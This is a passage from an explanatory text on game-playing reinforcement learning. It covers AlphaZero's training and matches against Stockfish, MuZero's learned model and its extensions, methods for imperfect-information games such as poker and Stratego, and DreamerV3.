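This process doesn't guarantee improvement, because the search can be wrong and the network may fail to learn what the search found. But Silver and colleagues saw steady progress, without the oscillations that earlier work on self-play had led them to expect. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, it showed a basic grasp of territory and of which groups of stones would survive. It mastered *ladders* surprisingly late. These long sequences of forced captures, which can run across the whole board, are among the first things people learn.

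### Nine hours on five thousand chips

DeepMind trained AlphaZero for 700,000 steps in each game, with 4,096 positions per step. About 5,000 TPUs generated the games. Training the networks took another 64 newer TPUs in the 2017 experiments and 16 in the 2018 version.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games of self-play (2017) | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time (2017) | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
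| Training time (2018) | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |

In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training. It trained for nine hours in total and played 44 million games against itself, or about 1,360 a second. Crowder (2018), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, mistakenly put all of these games in the first four hours. Training was fast because AlphaZero had so much hardware, and a single chip would have needed about five years to play the same games. AlphaZero also needed far more games than any person could play in a lifetime.

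### Results against the strongest programs

DeepMind played two sets of matches, publishing the first in the 2017 preprint and the second in the peer-reviewed paper of December 2018. All results are given from AlphaZero's perspective.

| Opponent | 2017, 100 games each | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess) | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Elmo (shogi) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | won 91.2% of games |
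| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 60 wins, 40 losses | won 61% of games |

DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), calls AlphaGo Zero the strongest Go player known, but the version that AlphaZero beat had trained for 700,000 steps. A larger version, trained for 3.1 million steps over 40 days, did not take part. The win still shows that AlphaZero could do without the symmetries of Go, which had given AlphaGo Zero eight times as much data from each game.

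### Was the 2017 chess match fair?

Many chess programmers accepted the scientific achievement but thought the match conditions had weakened Stockfish. In its coverage of the 2018 paper, chess24 listed three complaints: too little memory for Stockfish, an unusual number of processor cores, and a fixed minute for every move. Engines normally manage their own time, moving quickly when the choice is obvious and spending longer on critical positions. Stockfish's developers had worked on its time management, which the fixed minute made useless.

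The complaint about memory concerned the hash table, in which an engine stores positions it has already examined. The same position can arise from many orders of moves, so the table saves a lot of repeated work. Stockfish had one gigabyte for it. In the TalkChess discussion *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, one participant calculated that 70 million positions a second at 10 bytes each would overwrite about 700 megabytes every second. He argued that a table of that size was almost useless over a full minute. Another participant asked whether anyone had measured a benefit from a larger one.

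Another objection was that Stockfish had no library of prepared openings, which engines often use in tournaments. The Chessprogramming wiki also mentions a possible hardware advantage for AlphaZero, which ran on four TPUs while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors.

The 2018 match met most of these objections. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, which it could divide freely among its moves. Stockfish ran on 44 cores, as in the Top Chess Engine Championship, which it had won in 2016. According to the Chess.com report *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, Stockfish also had a 32-gigabyte hash table and endgame tables. Silver and colleagues ran further matches against a newer version of Stockfish, against a version with a strong opening library, and from the opening positions of the 2016 championship, and AlphaZero won them all.

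By the Elo formula, AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish shrank from about 100 points in 2017, when it scored 64%, to about 52 in 2018, when it scored 57.5%. The chess writer Albert Silver (2018), in *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, called the two results roughly the same and gave the lead as 104 points, but the 2018 record of 155 wins and 839 draws in 1,000 games does not support that figure. Better conditions for Stockfish probably explain part of the change, and longer thinking times may explain some of it too, since they tend to produce more draws. The critics were probably right that the first match had exaggerated the gap, but wrong if they expected a fair match to reverse the result.

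It is hard to say how much hardware helped AlphaZero, because Stockfish could not use TPUs and AlphaZero depended on them. Silver and colleagues compare each TPU to a Titan V, a high-end graphics card of the time, so AlphaZero's machine was expensive but not a supercomputer. They also reduced AlphaZero's thinking time. With a tenth of Stockfish's time, it still won the match while examining about one ten-thousandth as many positions. With a hundredth of Elmo's time, it won 46% of the games. These results make it unlikely that faster hardware alone decided the matches.

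### Leela Chess Zero and the new Stockfish

DeepMind published pseudocode for AlphaZero but did not release the program. In 2018 volunteers began to build Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the same principles, and donated computer time for its self-play games. The project's documentation, *Alphazero Primer*, gives the same selection formula as AlphaZero's and the same rule of playing the most-visited move. Researchers have been able to study Leela closely because anyone can download its networks.

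Stockfish then adopted neural networks. In 2017, Silver and colleagues had noted that alpha-beta programs with neural networks could not compete with those that used faster, hand-designed evaluations. Stockfish's developers overcame this disadvantage in 2020 with a small network that runs on ordinary processors. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update most of the calculation instead of repeating it. Stockfish later dropped its hand-written evaluation, and after 2020 it won the TCEC title repeatedly, often beating Leela in the final.

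Stockfish kept alpha-beta search and became stronger by learning to evaluate positions, as AlphaZero had done, so AlphaZero's victory did not show that Monte Carlo tree search is better for chess. Both kinds of search need the exact rules to work out what each move leads to.

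## How did MuZero learn both board games and video games?

MuZero kept AlphaZero's tree search but replaced the rules inside it with a learned model, a network that predicts what each action will lead to. Because this network can be trained from experience alone, people no longer had to supply the rules, and the search could be used in Atari games too. The model predicts only the reward, policy and value that the search uses, and doesn't have to predict the next board or screen.

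Most earlier learned models tried to predict much more than MuZero's did. Some predicted future screens pixel by pixel, so each step of a search took a lot of computation. Others compressed the screen into a shorter list of numbers but trained that list to reproduce the screen, which used much of the network's capacity on details that might not affect play. Errors could also grow from one predicted step to the next. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, these systems did not even learn more from the same amount of play than well-tuned model-free agents.

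### Three functions in one network

MuZero's network consists of three functions that train together:

- **Representation (h)** turns the recent observations into a hidden state, the list of numbers that stands for the current situation inside the network: s₀ = h(observations).
- **Dynamics (g)** takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state: (r₁, s₁) = g(s₀, a₁).
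- **Prediction (f)** takes a hidden state and outputs a policy and a value: (p₁, v₁) = f(s₁).

Suppose MuZero is playing Breakout and, before moving the paddle, evaluates moving left and then staying put. The representation function turns the latest frames into a hidden state, s₀. The dynamics function takes s₀ and "left", and returns a predicted reward of 0 and a new hidden state, s₁. It then takes s₁ and "stay", and returns a predicted reward of 1, for breaking a brick, and another hidden state, s₂. The prediction function gives s₂ a value of 5.

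The search runs the representation function once per decision and stores every hidden state it reaches in the tree. Each simulation therefore needs at most one new call to the dynamics function and one to the prediction function, and a search takes about as much computation as AlphaZero's.

In Atari, the representation function receives the last 32 colour frames, each 96 by 96 pixels, and the 32 actions that led to them. The actions are included because a joystick movement doesn't always have a visible effect. The function reduces this input from about 1.2 million numbers to 256 grids of 6 by 6, or 9,216 numbers. The dynamics function works only on these small grids, so an imagined step takes much less computation than processing a new screen. In board games, the grids are the size of the board. The dynamics function receives each move as one or more extra grids. For a stone in Go, this is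 a single grid with a 1 at the chosen point and 0 everywhere else.

### What replaced the rules inside the search

AlphaZero's search used the rules for three jobs, and Schrittwieser and colleagues found a substitute for each:

- **Working out the next position.** MuZero's dynamics function predicts the next hidden state.
- **Excluding illegal moves.** MuZero sets the probability of illegal moves to zero only at the top of the tree, where it can ask the game which moves are legal. Further down it relies on the network, which soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games.
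- **Recognising the end of a game.** MuZero's search doesn't check for this and can run on past a checkmate. During training, the program treats a finished game as a situation that never changes again, so the network learns to keep predicting the same result however many moves follow.

DeepMind's announcement, *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), says the system masters these games without needing to be told the rules. This fairly describes how it plans, but MuZero still benefits from the rules outside its search. The real game supplies the legal moves in the current position, carries out the chosen move and returns the result. People also designed the grids that represent boards and moves, much as they had for AlphaZero. For chess, they extended the input from the last 8 positions to the last 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly. A chess game can end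 in a draw when a position repeats, or after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and a few recent positions don't show whether either is about to happen.

### Training over five imagined steps

MuZero learns from recorded games, which it plays using its own search. For each training example, the program picks a moment in a record and gives the observations up to that moment to the representation function. It then applies the dynamics function five times in a row, using the five actions that MuZero actually took next. After each step it compares the network's predictions with the record:

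loss = Σ [ reward error(uₖ, rₖ) + value error(zₖ, vₖ) + policy error(πₖ, pₖ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs from k = 0, the starting moment, to k = 5. Here uₖ is the reward that the game gave and πₖ is the share of visits that the search gave to each action, as in AlphaZero. The target for the value, zₖ, depends on the kind of game. In board games it is the final result. In Atari the program uses multi-step learning, like Rainbow, with ten real rewards followed by the search's own estimate ν:

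z = u₁ + γ·u₂ + … + γ⁹·u₁₀ + γ¹⁰·ν

The reward term does not apply at k = 0, because the dynamics function, which predicts rewards, has not yet run. MuZero omits this term for board games. The last term discourages large parameters, as before.

The prediction at step five depends on s₅, which the network calculated from s₄, and so on back to s₀. If v₅ is wrong, gradient descent adjusts all three functions, including the representation function, which encoded the original screen. The researchers halve the gradient each time it passes back through the dynamics function, which keeps the total adjustment to that function steady. The record also contains the next five screens, but this calculation doesn't use them as inputs or targets.

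A mathematical result from control theory suggests why MuZero is trained to predict several steps ahead instead of one. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler problem, in which a controller tries to keep a noisy linear system steady at low cost. Tian and colleagues proved that a model trained only to predict costs, much as MuZero's model is, leads to a nearly optimal controller. They also found a possible fault in learning from one step at a time. Rotating the hidden state doesn't change the costs, just as rotating a map doesn't change the distances on it. The representation function and the dynamics function may therefore learn different orientations, so that the second predicted step starts from a state in the wrong orientation. Predicting several steps avoids this because the dynamics function has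 to take its own output as input. Tian and colleagues instead used a separate correction to align the two orientations. Their proof covers linear systems with random control inputs, so it supports MuZero's design but doesn't guarantee anything about chess or Atari.

To cope with the different sizes of Atari rewards, MuZero doesn't clip them as DQN did. It compresses rewards and values with the function

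sign(x) · (√(|x| + 1) − 1 + 0.001·x)

which turns 100 into about 9 and 10,000 into about 109. Large rewards still count for more than small ones, but they no longer produce enormous errors. The network then spreads its prediction over the 601 whole numbers from −300 to 300. A target of 3.7, for example, becomes a weight of 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4. Schrittwieser and colleagues found training on these weights more stable than using a squared error.

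### Why the hidden state need not show the board or the screen

The loss does not require the hidden state to resemble what the player sees. Two hidden states that lead to the same rewards, values and policies are equally good, even if one contains a full picture of the screen and the other leaves most of it out. Schrittwieser and colleagues illustrate this in their announcement with the example of rain, where knowing that an umbrella will keep you dry is more useful than predicting the pattern of the raindrops.

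Grimm (2020) formalizes this idea in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The definition uses the *Bellman update*, the kind of calculation behind DQN's target, applied to the value of a state. Two models are *value equivalent* if they give the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of guesses at the values. Fewer models qualify as these sets grow. If the sets include every policy and every guess, only a perfect copy of the environment qualifies, which would defeat the purpose of allowing a simpler model.

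Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, avoided this by replacing arbitrary guesses with true values. Their condition is

value of π in the model = value of π in the real environment, for every policy π in the set

Many models can satisfy this even when the set contains every possible policy. Suppose a version of Breakout had clouds drifting behind the bricks. A model could freeze the clouds, reverse them or leave them out, and all its values would still be right. Grimm and colleagues proved that a policy that is optimal in any such model is also optimal in the real environment, so a planner can ignore the clouds and still find an optimal policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this kind of model as misspecified in a way that suits the task, since it gets the values right even when it gets the observations wrong.

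The theory came after MuZero but fits it reasonably well. Grimm and colleagues showed that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's loss also reduces an upper limit on the model's error as measured by their condition. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) points out that this result applies to a simplified version of the loss. Grimm and colleagues also used the connection to modify MuZero and got a small but significant improvement on Atari.

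The guarantee of optimal play requires more than MuZero's training provides, though. It holds if the model is right about every *deterministic* policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. If the model is wrong about even one, and that one is the best, it may undervalue that policy and the planner may never choose it. MuZero trains only on games it has played, so it has little evidence about policies very different from its own, and experiments are needed to show whether its model is good enough for planning. The freedom of the hidden state also makes the system harder to understand. People can't simply read a position off it, so later researchers had to run separate studies to find out what it contains.

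### A worked backup

AlphaZero's search passes a single value back up the tree, because a board game has no rewards before the end. MuZero also has to collect the rewards along the way and discount them. In the Breakout example, the rewards were 0 and 1 and the network gave the last hidden state a value of 5. With a discount factor of 0.997, the estimated return from moving left is

0 + 0.997 × 1 + 0.997² × 5 = 5.97

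If this is the first simulation to try "left", 5.97 is also the average Q that the search stores for it.

This number would be a problem for AlphaZero's selection rule, which adds Q to an exploration bonus. For an action with a probability of 0.3 and one visit out of nine, the bonus is 1.25 × 0.3 × 3 / 2 = 0.56. In chess, where values stay between the value of a loss and that of a win, a bonus of this size can change which move the search explores next. In an Atari game with values in the thousands, it would make no difference, and the search would keep following the action that looked best at first.

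MuZero therefore rescales each Q using the lowest and highest values found so far anywhere in the tree. If these are 2 and 8, then

(5.97 − 2) / (8 − 2) = 0.66

If another game awards a thousand times as many points for the same events, the estimate becomes 5,970 and the range runs from 2,000 to 8,000, but the rescaled value is still 0.66. The same search rule and constants can therefore be used for games with any scale of points. Dividing by the highest possible score in each game would have required looking up that score, which is the sort of game-specific knowledge the researchers wanted to avoid. However, when all the values in the tree are nearly the same, rescaling stretches tiny differences over the whole range from 0 to 1.

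### What still differed between board games and Atari

MuZero uses one algorithm for both kinds of game, but not identical settings.

| | Chess, shogi and Go | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations per move | 800 | 50 |
| Discount factor | 1 | 0.997 |
| Input | last 8 positions (100 in chess) | last 32 frames and 32 actions |
| Target for the value | final result | next 10 rewards, then the search's estimate |
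| Loss for the value | squared error | cross-entropy over 601 numbers |
| Positions per training step | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| Choice of training positions | all equally likely | large errors more likely |
| Chips (TPUs) for playing and for training, per game | 1,000 and 16 | 32 and 8 |

Most of these differences follow from the games. For example, Atari needs fewer simulations than Go because it has far fewer possible actions. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that scores were not very sensitive to the exact number of simulations. They took many of the settings from earlier systems, using AlphaZero's for the board games and R2D2's discount factor for Atari. All 57 Atari games shared one set of settings.

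Each game also had its own training run, starting from random parameters, so nothing learned in one game carried over to another. The results for 57 Atari games and three board games therefore come from at least 60 separate networks.

### Results

MuZero matched AlphaZero's playing strength in chess and shogi. In Go, it was slightly stronger than AlphaZero when both programs ran 800 simulations per move. MuZero also did less calculation for each position in the Go tree, since its network was 16 blocks of layers deep and AlphaZero's was 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that hidden states may save work, though they did not test this directly. MuZero's dynamics function starts from a hidden state that already contains the results of earlier analysis, while AlphaZero's network analyses every new position from scratch.

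For Atari, the researchers' results table compares agents that had a lot of practice separately from agents that had little. All the agents in the table except MuZero are model-free.

| Agent | Frames of play per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| Rainbow | 200 million | 231% | not given |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | not given |
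| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero beat R2D2, the previous leader, in 42 of 57 Atari games after about half as much training. It trained on 20 billion frames per game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. Training took 12 hours per game on 40 chips.

MuZero scored above 25,000% on three games (Time Pilot, Assault and Krull), which together account for more than a quarter of its mean score. Its median game was River Raid, at 2,041%. The Agent57 team gave MuZero's median as 2,382%, which is its score on Seaquest, the next game up, so their comparison probably ranked one game differently.

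MuZero scored below the human reference in six games. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge and almost nothing in Venture, and it did worse than random play in Skiing and Solaris. Search helped little in such games. Unlike Agent57, MuZero gets no bonus for novelty. If it never reaches a reward, its model learns to predict zero everywhere, so a longer search still returns zero. In Skiing, the discount factor of 0.997 per decision also gives the reward at the finish very little weight.

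### Reanalyze: learning more from old games

The second version, MuZero Reanalyze, learns more from each recorded game. The search results in an old record come from an older and weaker network, so Reanalyze searches the recorded positions again with the latest parameters and trains on the new visit shares. The recorded actions and rewards don't change. If MuZero once moved left in Breakout and missed the ball, a later search from the same screen may give more visits to moving right, and the network can learn this without playing the game again.

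According to the 2019 paper, Schrittwieser and colleagues used fresh search results in 80% of training updates, although their later announcement gives 90%. They also used each position about 20 times as often as in standard MuZero. Because this increases the risk of overfitting to old values, they reduced the weight of the value error to a quarter and calculated the value targets with a target network, as DQN does. Reanalyze reached a median score of 731%, compared with 431% for LASER, the best earlier result at 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. Standard MuZero scored nearly three times as high as Reanalyze but trained on 100 times as many frames.

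### How much did the search contribute?

Schrittwieser and colleagues ran several experiments to find out what planning with a learned model adds. In Go, they increased the trained program's time for each search from about 0.1 seconds, as used in training, to 50 seconds. This raised its rating by more than 1,000 Elo points, according to the announcement, which means it should win over 99% of games against the faster version. AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules, improved by almost the same amount.

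MuZero did not fall behind AlphaZero as searches grew longer, which is the strongest evidence that its model is good enough for planning. Training had applied the dynamics function only five times in a row, and a long search can go much deeper. If small errors had built up along the way, MuZero should have fallen behind.

Longer searches helped MuZero less in Atari than in Go. Its Atari networks were trained with 50 simulations per decision. In tests, scores improved slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and fell a little in much longer searches. MuZero did well even with a single simulation, which means playing straight from the network's policy. The researchers suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go, so deeper searches add errors as well as information. Most Atari decisions may also need little planning once the policy is good, and the experiment doesn't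 distinguish between these explanations.

MuZero's policy learned from search results throughout training, so its strength at the end doesn't mean that search was unnecessary. To test the role of search in training, the team trained a version of MuZero by Q-learning on one game, Ms. Pac-Man. They kept the network size and amount of training the same, replaced the policy and value outputs with action values like DQN's, and removed the search. This version matched R2D2's final score, but it learned more slowly than standard MuZero and ended far below it. The researchers conjecture that search results are a better training signal than Q-learning's targets, which depend heavily on the network's own guesses. However, the experiment removed the search and replaced the training objective at the same time, so it can't separate their effects, and a result from one game is weak evidence about all 57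 Atari games.

Another set of runs on Ms. Pac-Man changed only the amount of search during training. For a fair comparison, all the trained networks then played with 50 simulations per decision. More search during training led to faster learning and higher scores. But MuZero still learned to play well with only six simulations per decision, too few to try each of the game's eight possible actions once. The network evidently applies what it learns about one action or situation to others.

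### Chance and hidden information

MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, meaning it returns exactly one next hidden state for each action. This suits chess and Go, where a move has only one result, and most Atari games, because the emulator contains almost no randomness. Schrittwieser and colleagues left games of chance for future work.

A deterministic model can partly cope with chance by averaging. If an action leads to a state worth 10 half the time and a state worth 0 the other half, the model can predict a single hidden state worth 5. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan et al., 2025) proved that one-step predictions of this kind can be accurate even in a random environment. But an average doesn't let the search plan a different reply to each outcome. In backgammon, a player needs a good move for every possible roll of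 the dice, and a tree with one branch per action has no separate branches for the rolls.

Replacing the deterministic model with a random one isn't enough, because MuZero's loss penalises a correct random model. Voelcker and colleagues showed that when the model produces outcomes at random, the loss contains an extra term equal to the variance of their values. In the example, a correct model returns 10 or 0 with equal probability, so the variance is 25. A model that always returns a state worth 5 avoids this penalty, so training favours it. Voelcker and colleagues found that subtracting an estimate of the variance corrects the model, but the program then has to learn the values of individual states by another method. *λ-models* (2023) had already reported a similar bias and noted that nearly all common test environments are deterministic, which may explain why the bias had attracted little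 attention. A 2022 successor to MuZero handles chance by giving random events their own nodes in the tree.

MuZero is also limited in games with hidden information. In video games, it can use earlier frames to infer some of what a single screen leaves out. But in poker, earlier play doesn't reveal the opponent's cards for certain, and a good player must also consider what the opponent can infer from each bet. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that their method does not directly address such games.

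## Which other general methods have worked across different games?

MuZero could not plan separately for each possible dice roll, did not address hidden cards, and needed years of play to reach its best Atari scores. Training AlphaZero took thousands of chips. Researchers have since found ways around each of these limits, but most involve trade-offs, and no single system avoids all the limits.

### Giving chance its own branches

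*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, 2022) describes how Stochastic MuZero includes random events in its search tree by dividing each step of a game in two. The player's action leads to an *afterstate*, the situation after the move but before anything random happens. A chance event then leads to the next state. In backgammon, the afterstate is the board after one player has moved and before the other has rolled the dice.

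The tree therefore alternates between decision nodes and chance nodes. At a decision node, the search picks an action by MuZero's usual selection rule. At a chance node, it samples an outcome from the model's predicted probabilities. In backgammon, a double six comes up once in 36 rolls and a six and a five twice in 36, so 800 simulations through one chance node would follow them about 22 and 44 times, respectively. Each of the 21 distinct rolls gets its own subtree, so the search can find a different reply to each.

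The model isn't told about dice, so it has to learn its own codes for chance outcomes. During training, an extra network turns what happened next into a code from a fixed list. The model learns to predict how likely each code is after each afterstate, and the dynamics function learns which state follows from each code. Because the code identifies the outcome, the dynamics function no longer has to average over the possible outcomes. The model settled on 21 outcomes in backgammon, which is the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and on one in Go, where nothing is random.

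Stochastic MuZero matched ordinary MuZero in Go. In backgammon it outperformed the Grandmaster setting of GNUbg, a strong open-source program. GNUbg examines several million positions per move, and Stochastic MuZero searched far fewer. It also strongly outperformed MuZero in 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which a new tile appears on a random square after every move. Schrittwieser calls its 2048 results superior to those of the best earlier agents, which had the game's real simulator. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) gives Stochastic MuZero's average as about 510,000 points and calls this comparable to other learning algorithms. On either account, its results with a learned model were at least comparable to those of programs that had the rules.

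Chance nodes make the search tree much wider. A turn in backgammon has about 20 legal moves and 21 possible rolls, which gives some 420 continuations. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that more branching means a shallower search. The same paper found that MuZero's deterministic model did surprisingly well in some random environments, partly because its policy steered the search away from branches where the model was wrong. Chance nodes may therefore not be worth the extra branching in every game with some randomness. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes one way to reduce the computation, which is to combine chance nodes with Gumbel AlphaZero, a version of the search that needs fewer simulations.

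### Learning an Atari game in two hours

Even MuZero Reanalyze needed 39 days of play for each Atari game. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which learns each game from 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. Across 26 games, it reached a mean human-normalised score of 194% and a median of 109%.

EfficientZero is MuZero with three additions. The most important one uses the screens that followed each recorded moment, which MuZero's training ignores. When the program moves left in Breakout, for example, the dynamics function predicts the next hidden state, and the representation function calculates one from the screen that actually came next. A new term in the loss penalizes the difference between the predicted and calculated states. Every step of play provides this training signal, including the many steps that earn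 no points.

EfficientZero also predicts the sum of the rewards over several steps, because the search needs only the total and it is hard to predict whether the ball will hit a brick on the third step or the fourth. The last change is to how the program uses old records, whose later actions may be ones that the current policy would no longer choose. The program uses fewer of the recorded rewards and switches sooner to an estimate from a fresh search. When the researchers removed the additions one at a time, removing the hidden-state comparison lowered the mean score the most, by more than half.

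*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to continuous actions, such as the force applied at a robot's joint. The search can't try every possible force, so it samples a few and compares them. With limited practice, the new version beat DreamerV3, a leading method that learns from imagined play, on 50 of 66 tasks.

Both versions reduce the amount of play needed more than the amount of computation, since they still search at every decision and repeat the search on old records. The 26 games do not include Montezuma's Revenge, where two hours of play might not produce a single reward.

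### Why poker defeats ordinary tree search

Schrittwieser suggests that hidden cards can also be treated as a kind of chance, since they look random to the player who can't see them. But unlike dice, an opponent with hidden cards reacts to how the player behaves.

A small betting game shows the problem. Two players each put one chip in the pot. The bettor gets an ace or a queen with equal probability, and the caller always has a king. The bettor can check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet two more chips. If the bettor bets, the caller can fold or add two chips to call. The bettor should always bet with an ace, which can't lose. Betting with a queen is a bluff, and the bettor has to decide how often to do it. The table shows the bettor's average takings per hand, counting a lost bet as −2.

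| The bettor bluffs with the queen | If the caller always folds | If the caller always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Always | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Half the time | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A caller who notices that the bettor never bluffs will always fold, and one who notices that the bettor always bluffs will always call, so the bettor gets only 1.0 in either case. Bluffing half the time guarantees the bettor 1.5. If the caller also calls half the time, neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. This is called a *Nash equilibrium*.

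The simplest way to use tree search here is to guess the hidden card and search as if both cards were face up. In that search, the caller always calls a bet made with the queen and folds to one made with the ace. Bluffing therefore seems to lose two chips every time, so the program never bluffs. The mistake is letting the caller respond differently to two bets that look identical.

Correcting this mistake isn't enough. If the caller calls with probability c, a bluff is worth 2 − 4c chips, and checking with the queen is worth nothing. At equilibrium c is one half, so the two actions are worth the same, and a search for the highest-value action can't discover that it should bluff half the time. In chess, the value of a position doesn't depend on how the players reached it, but with hidden information, as Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scalable decision-making for games of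 imperfect information*, the value of a decision also depends on the policies that players used earlier, because those determine what each action reveals.

Programs based on AlphaZero can do reasonably well in games with hidden information. AlphaZero's planning can't be applied directly, because it assumes that the player sees everything, but *AlphaZe∗∗* found adapted versions surprisingly strong. More search isn't guaranteed to bring these versions closer to equilibrium.

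### Student of Games

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2023) combined AlphaZero's self-play and guided search with game-theory methods that had already succeeded in poker. The system searches over what both players can see and a list of every hand each player might hold, with its probability. Its network takes the whole list as input and returns a value and a policy for each possible hand.

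The search improves its policies by *counterfactual regret minimization*. For each hand and action, the program adds up how much more the action would have earned than the policy it was using. This total is the action's regret, and the program gives higher probability to actions with higher regret. Suppose the search starts with a bettor who never bluffs and a caller who always folds. A bluff would have gained two chips, so its regret rises by 2 and the bettor begins to bluff. Calling then becomes profitable and its regret rises, which makes bluffing less attractive. The policies keep shifting back and forth, but their averages settle towards bluffing half the time and calling half the time.

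Student of Games alternates between these updates and expanding the tree where play looks promising. When its network evaluates a situation at the edge of the tree, the program can later run a new search from that situation and use the result as a training target. In chess and Go each player has only one possible "hand", so the same algorithm works without changes.

The team proved that the method approaches perfect play as it uses more computation and its network becomes more accurate. It beat Slumbot, the strongest openly available program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It also beat the best previous program at Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive whose position is usually hidden. It was strong in chess and Go but clearly weaker than AlphaZero. One likely reason is that it spends computation on updating regrets throughout the tree, which games without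 hidden information don't require. Like AlphaZero, it needs to be given the rules.

### When there are too many possible hands

Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible two-card hands, so listing them all is practical. In Stratego, a war game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, far too many to list.

A network can also improve by playing itself, without any reasoning about equilibrium. Researchers had long distrusted this approach because the policies can keep cycling as each adapts to the other, as in the bluffing game. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) tested this concern in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. Policy gradient methods raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. The researchers compared them with several families of specialised methods, including some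 based on regret, by calculating how much a perfect opponent could win against each trained policy. A bettor who never bluffs, for example, gives up 0.5 chips per hand. Over thousands of training runs on five games, the specialised methods did no better than the general ones. The games had to be small enough for an exact calculation, so the result is only indirect evidence about Stratego.

Sokota and colleagues provide more direct evidence with Ataraxos, which learned Stratego by self-play. To prevent cycles, its training penalises policies that become too predictable and limits how far each update can move the policy. Both the penalty and the update size start large and shrink during training. A separate *belief network* learns to guess the opponent's pieces from the play so far, so Ataraxos doesn't have to list every possible arrangement. Before each move, the program samples likely arrangements,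 plays out candidate moves in each, and uses the results to make one more small update to its policy for that decision. Because the update adjusts the probability of each move instead of choosing the move with the best average result, Ataraxos can still play unpredictably.

In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer could study its play for three weeks while Ataraxos stayed the same, so the conditions, if anything, favoured him. Training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier industrial projects had spent millions on computation without surpassing the best human players. Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques to beat three world champions at a shorter form of Stratego and the best programs at the Chinese card game dou dizhu. They also set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative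 card game. They did not report results for chess or Go, so Ataraxos hasn't replaced Student of Games as a single method for both kinds of game.

### Learning inside imagined play

DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and then practises inside the model. It doesn't use tree search. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) described it in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, published in *Nature*.

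Its *world model* learns from recorded play. An encoder compresses each screen into a short code, and a recurrent network keeps a memory of what has happened so far. The model uses this memory and the chosen action to predict the next code, the reward, and whether the game will continue. A decoder also reconstructs the screen from the memory and the code. Training reduces the errors in the predictions and the reconstructions together, and it makes the codes easier to predict.

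The program then starts from a recorded moment and imagines about 15 steps. At each step, the policy chooses an action and the model predicts what happens next. A second network estimates the value of each imagined state, and the policy learns to favour actions that lead to higher imagined returns. When DreamerV3 plays the real game, it just follows this policy, so each decision is quick.

DreamerV3's results suggest that predicting the screen helps, at least for this kind of method, although MuZero's designers had avoided it. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the reconstruction error from training the model's internal representation, performance fell much more than when they stopped the reward and value errors from training it. Like EfficientZero's gains, this suggests that a program can learn a lot from its observations while rewards are scarce.

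The researchers used one set of settings for more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, three-dimensional mazes and simulated robots. To cope with rewards of very different sizes, DreamerV3 compresses large numbers even more strongly than MuZero does, with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 100 into 4.6 and 10,000 into 9.2. It also divides imagined returns by the range that most of them fall into, but only when this range is larger than 1. Large returns therefore shrink to a standard size, while tiny differences remain tiny. If a program has found almost no rewards, stretching those differences would only amplify noise.

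The best-known result comes from Minecraft, a game set in a randomly generated world of blocks. To get a diamond, the player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and then smelt the iron to make a pickaxe that can mine diamonds. DreamerV3 was the first program to do this from scratch, without human examples or a series of easier practice tasks. Every trained copy found diamonds within 100 million steps. The program received a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way to the diamond, and the researchers made blocks break faster because a policy that picks actions at random rarely holds a button down long enough to break one. The result is still impressive given how long the sequence is, but it doesn't show that DreamerV3 could find a diamond without intermediate rewards.

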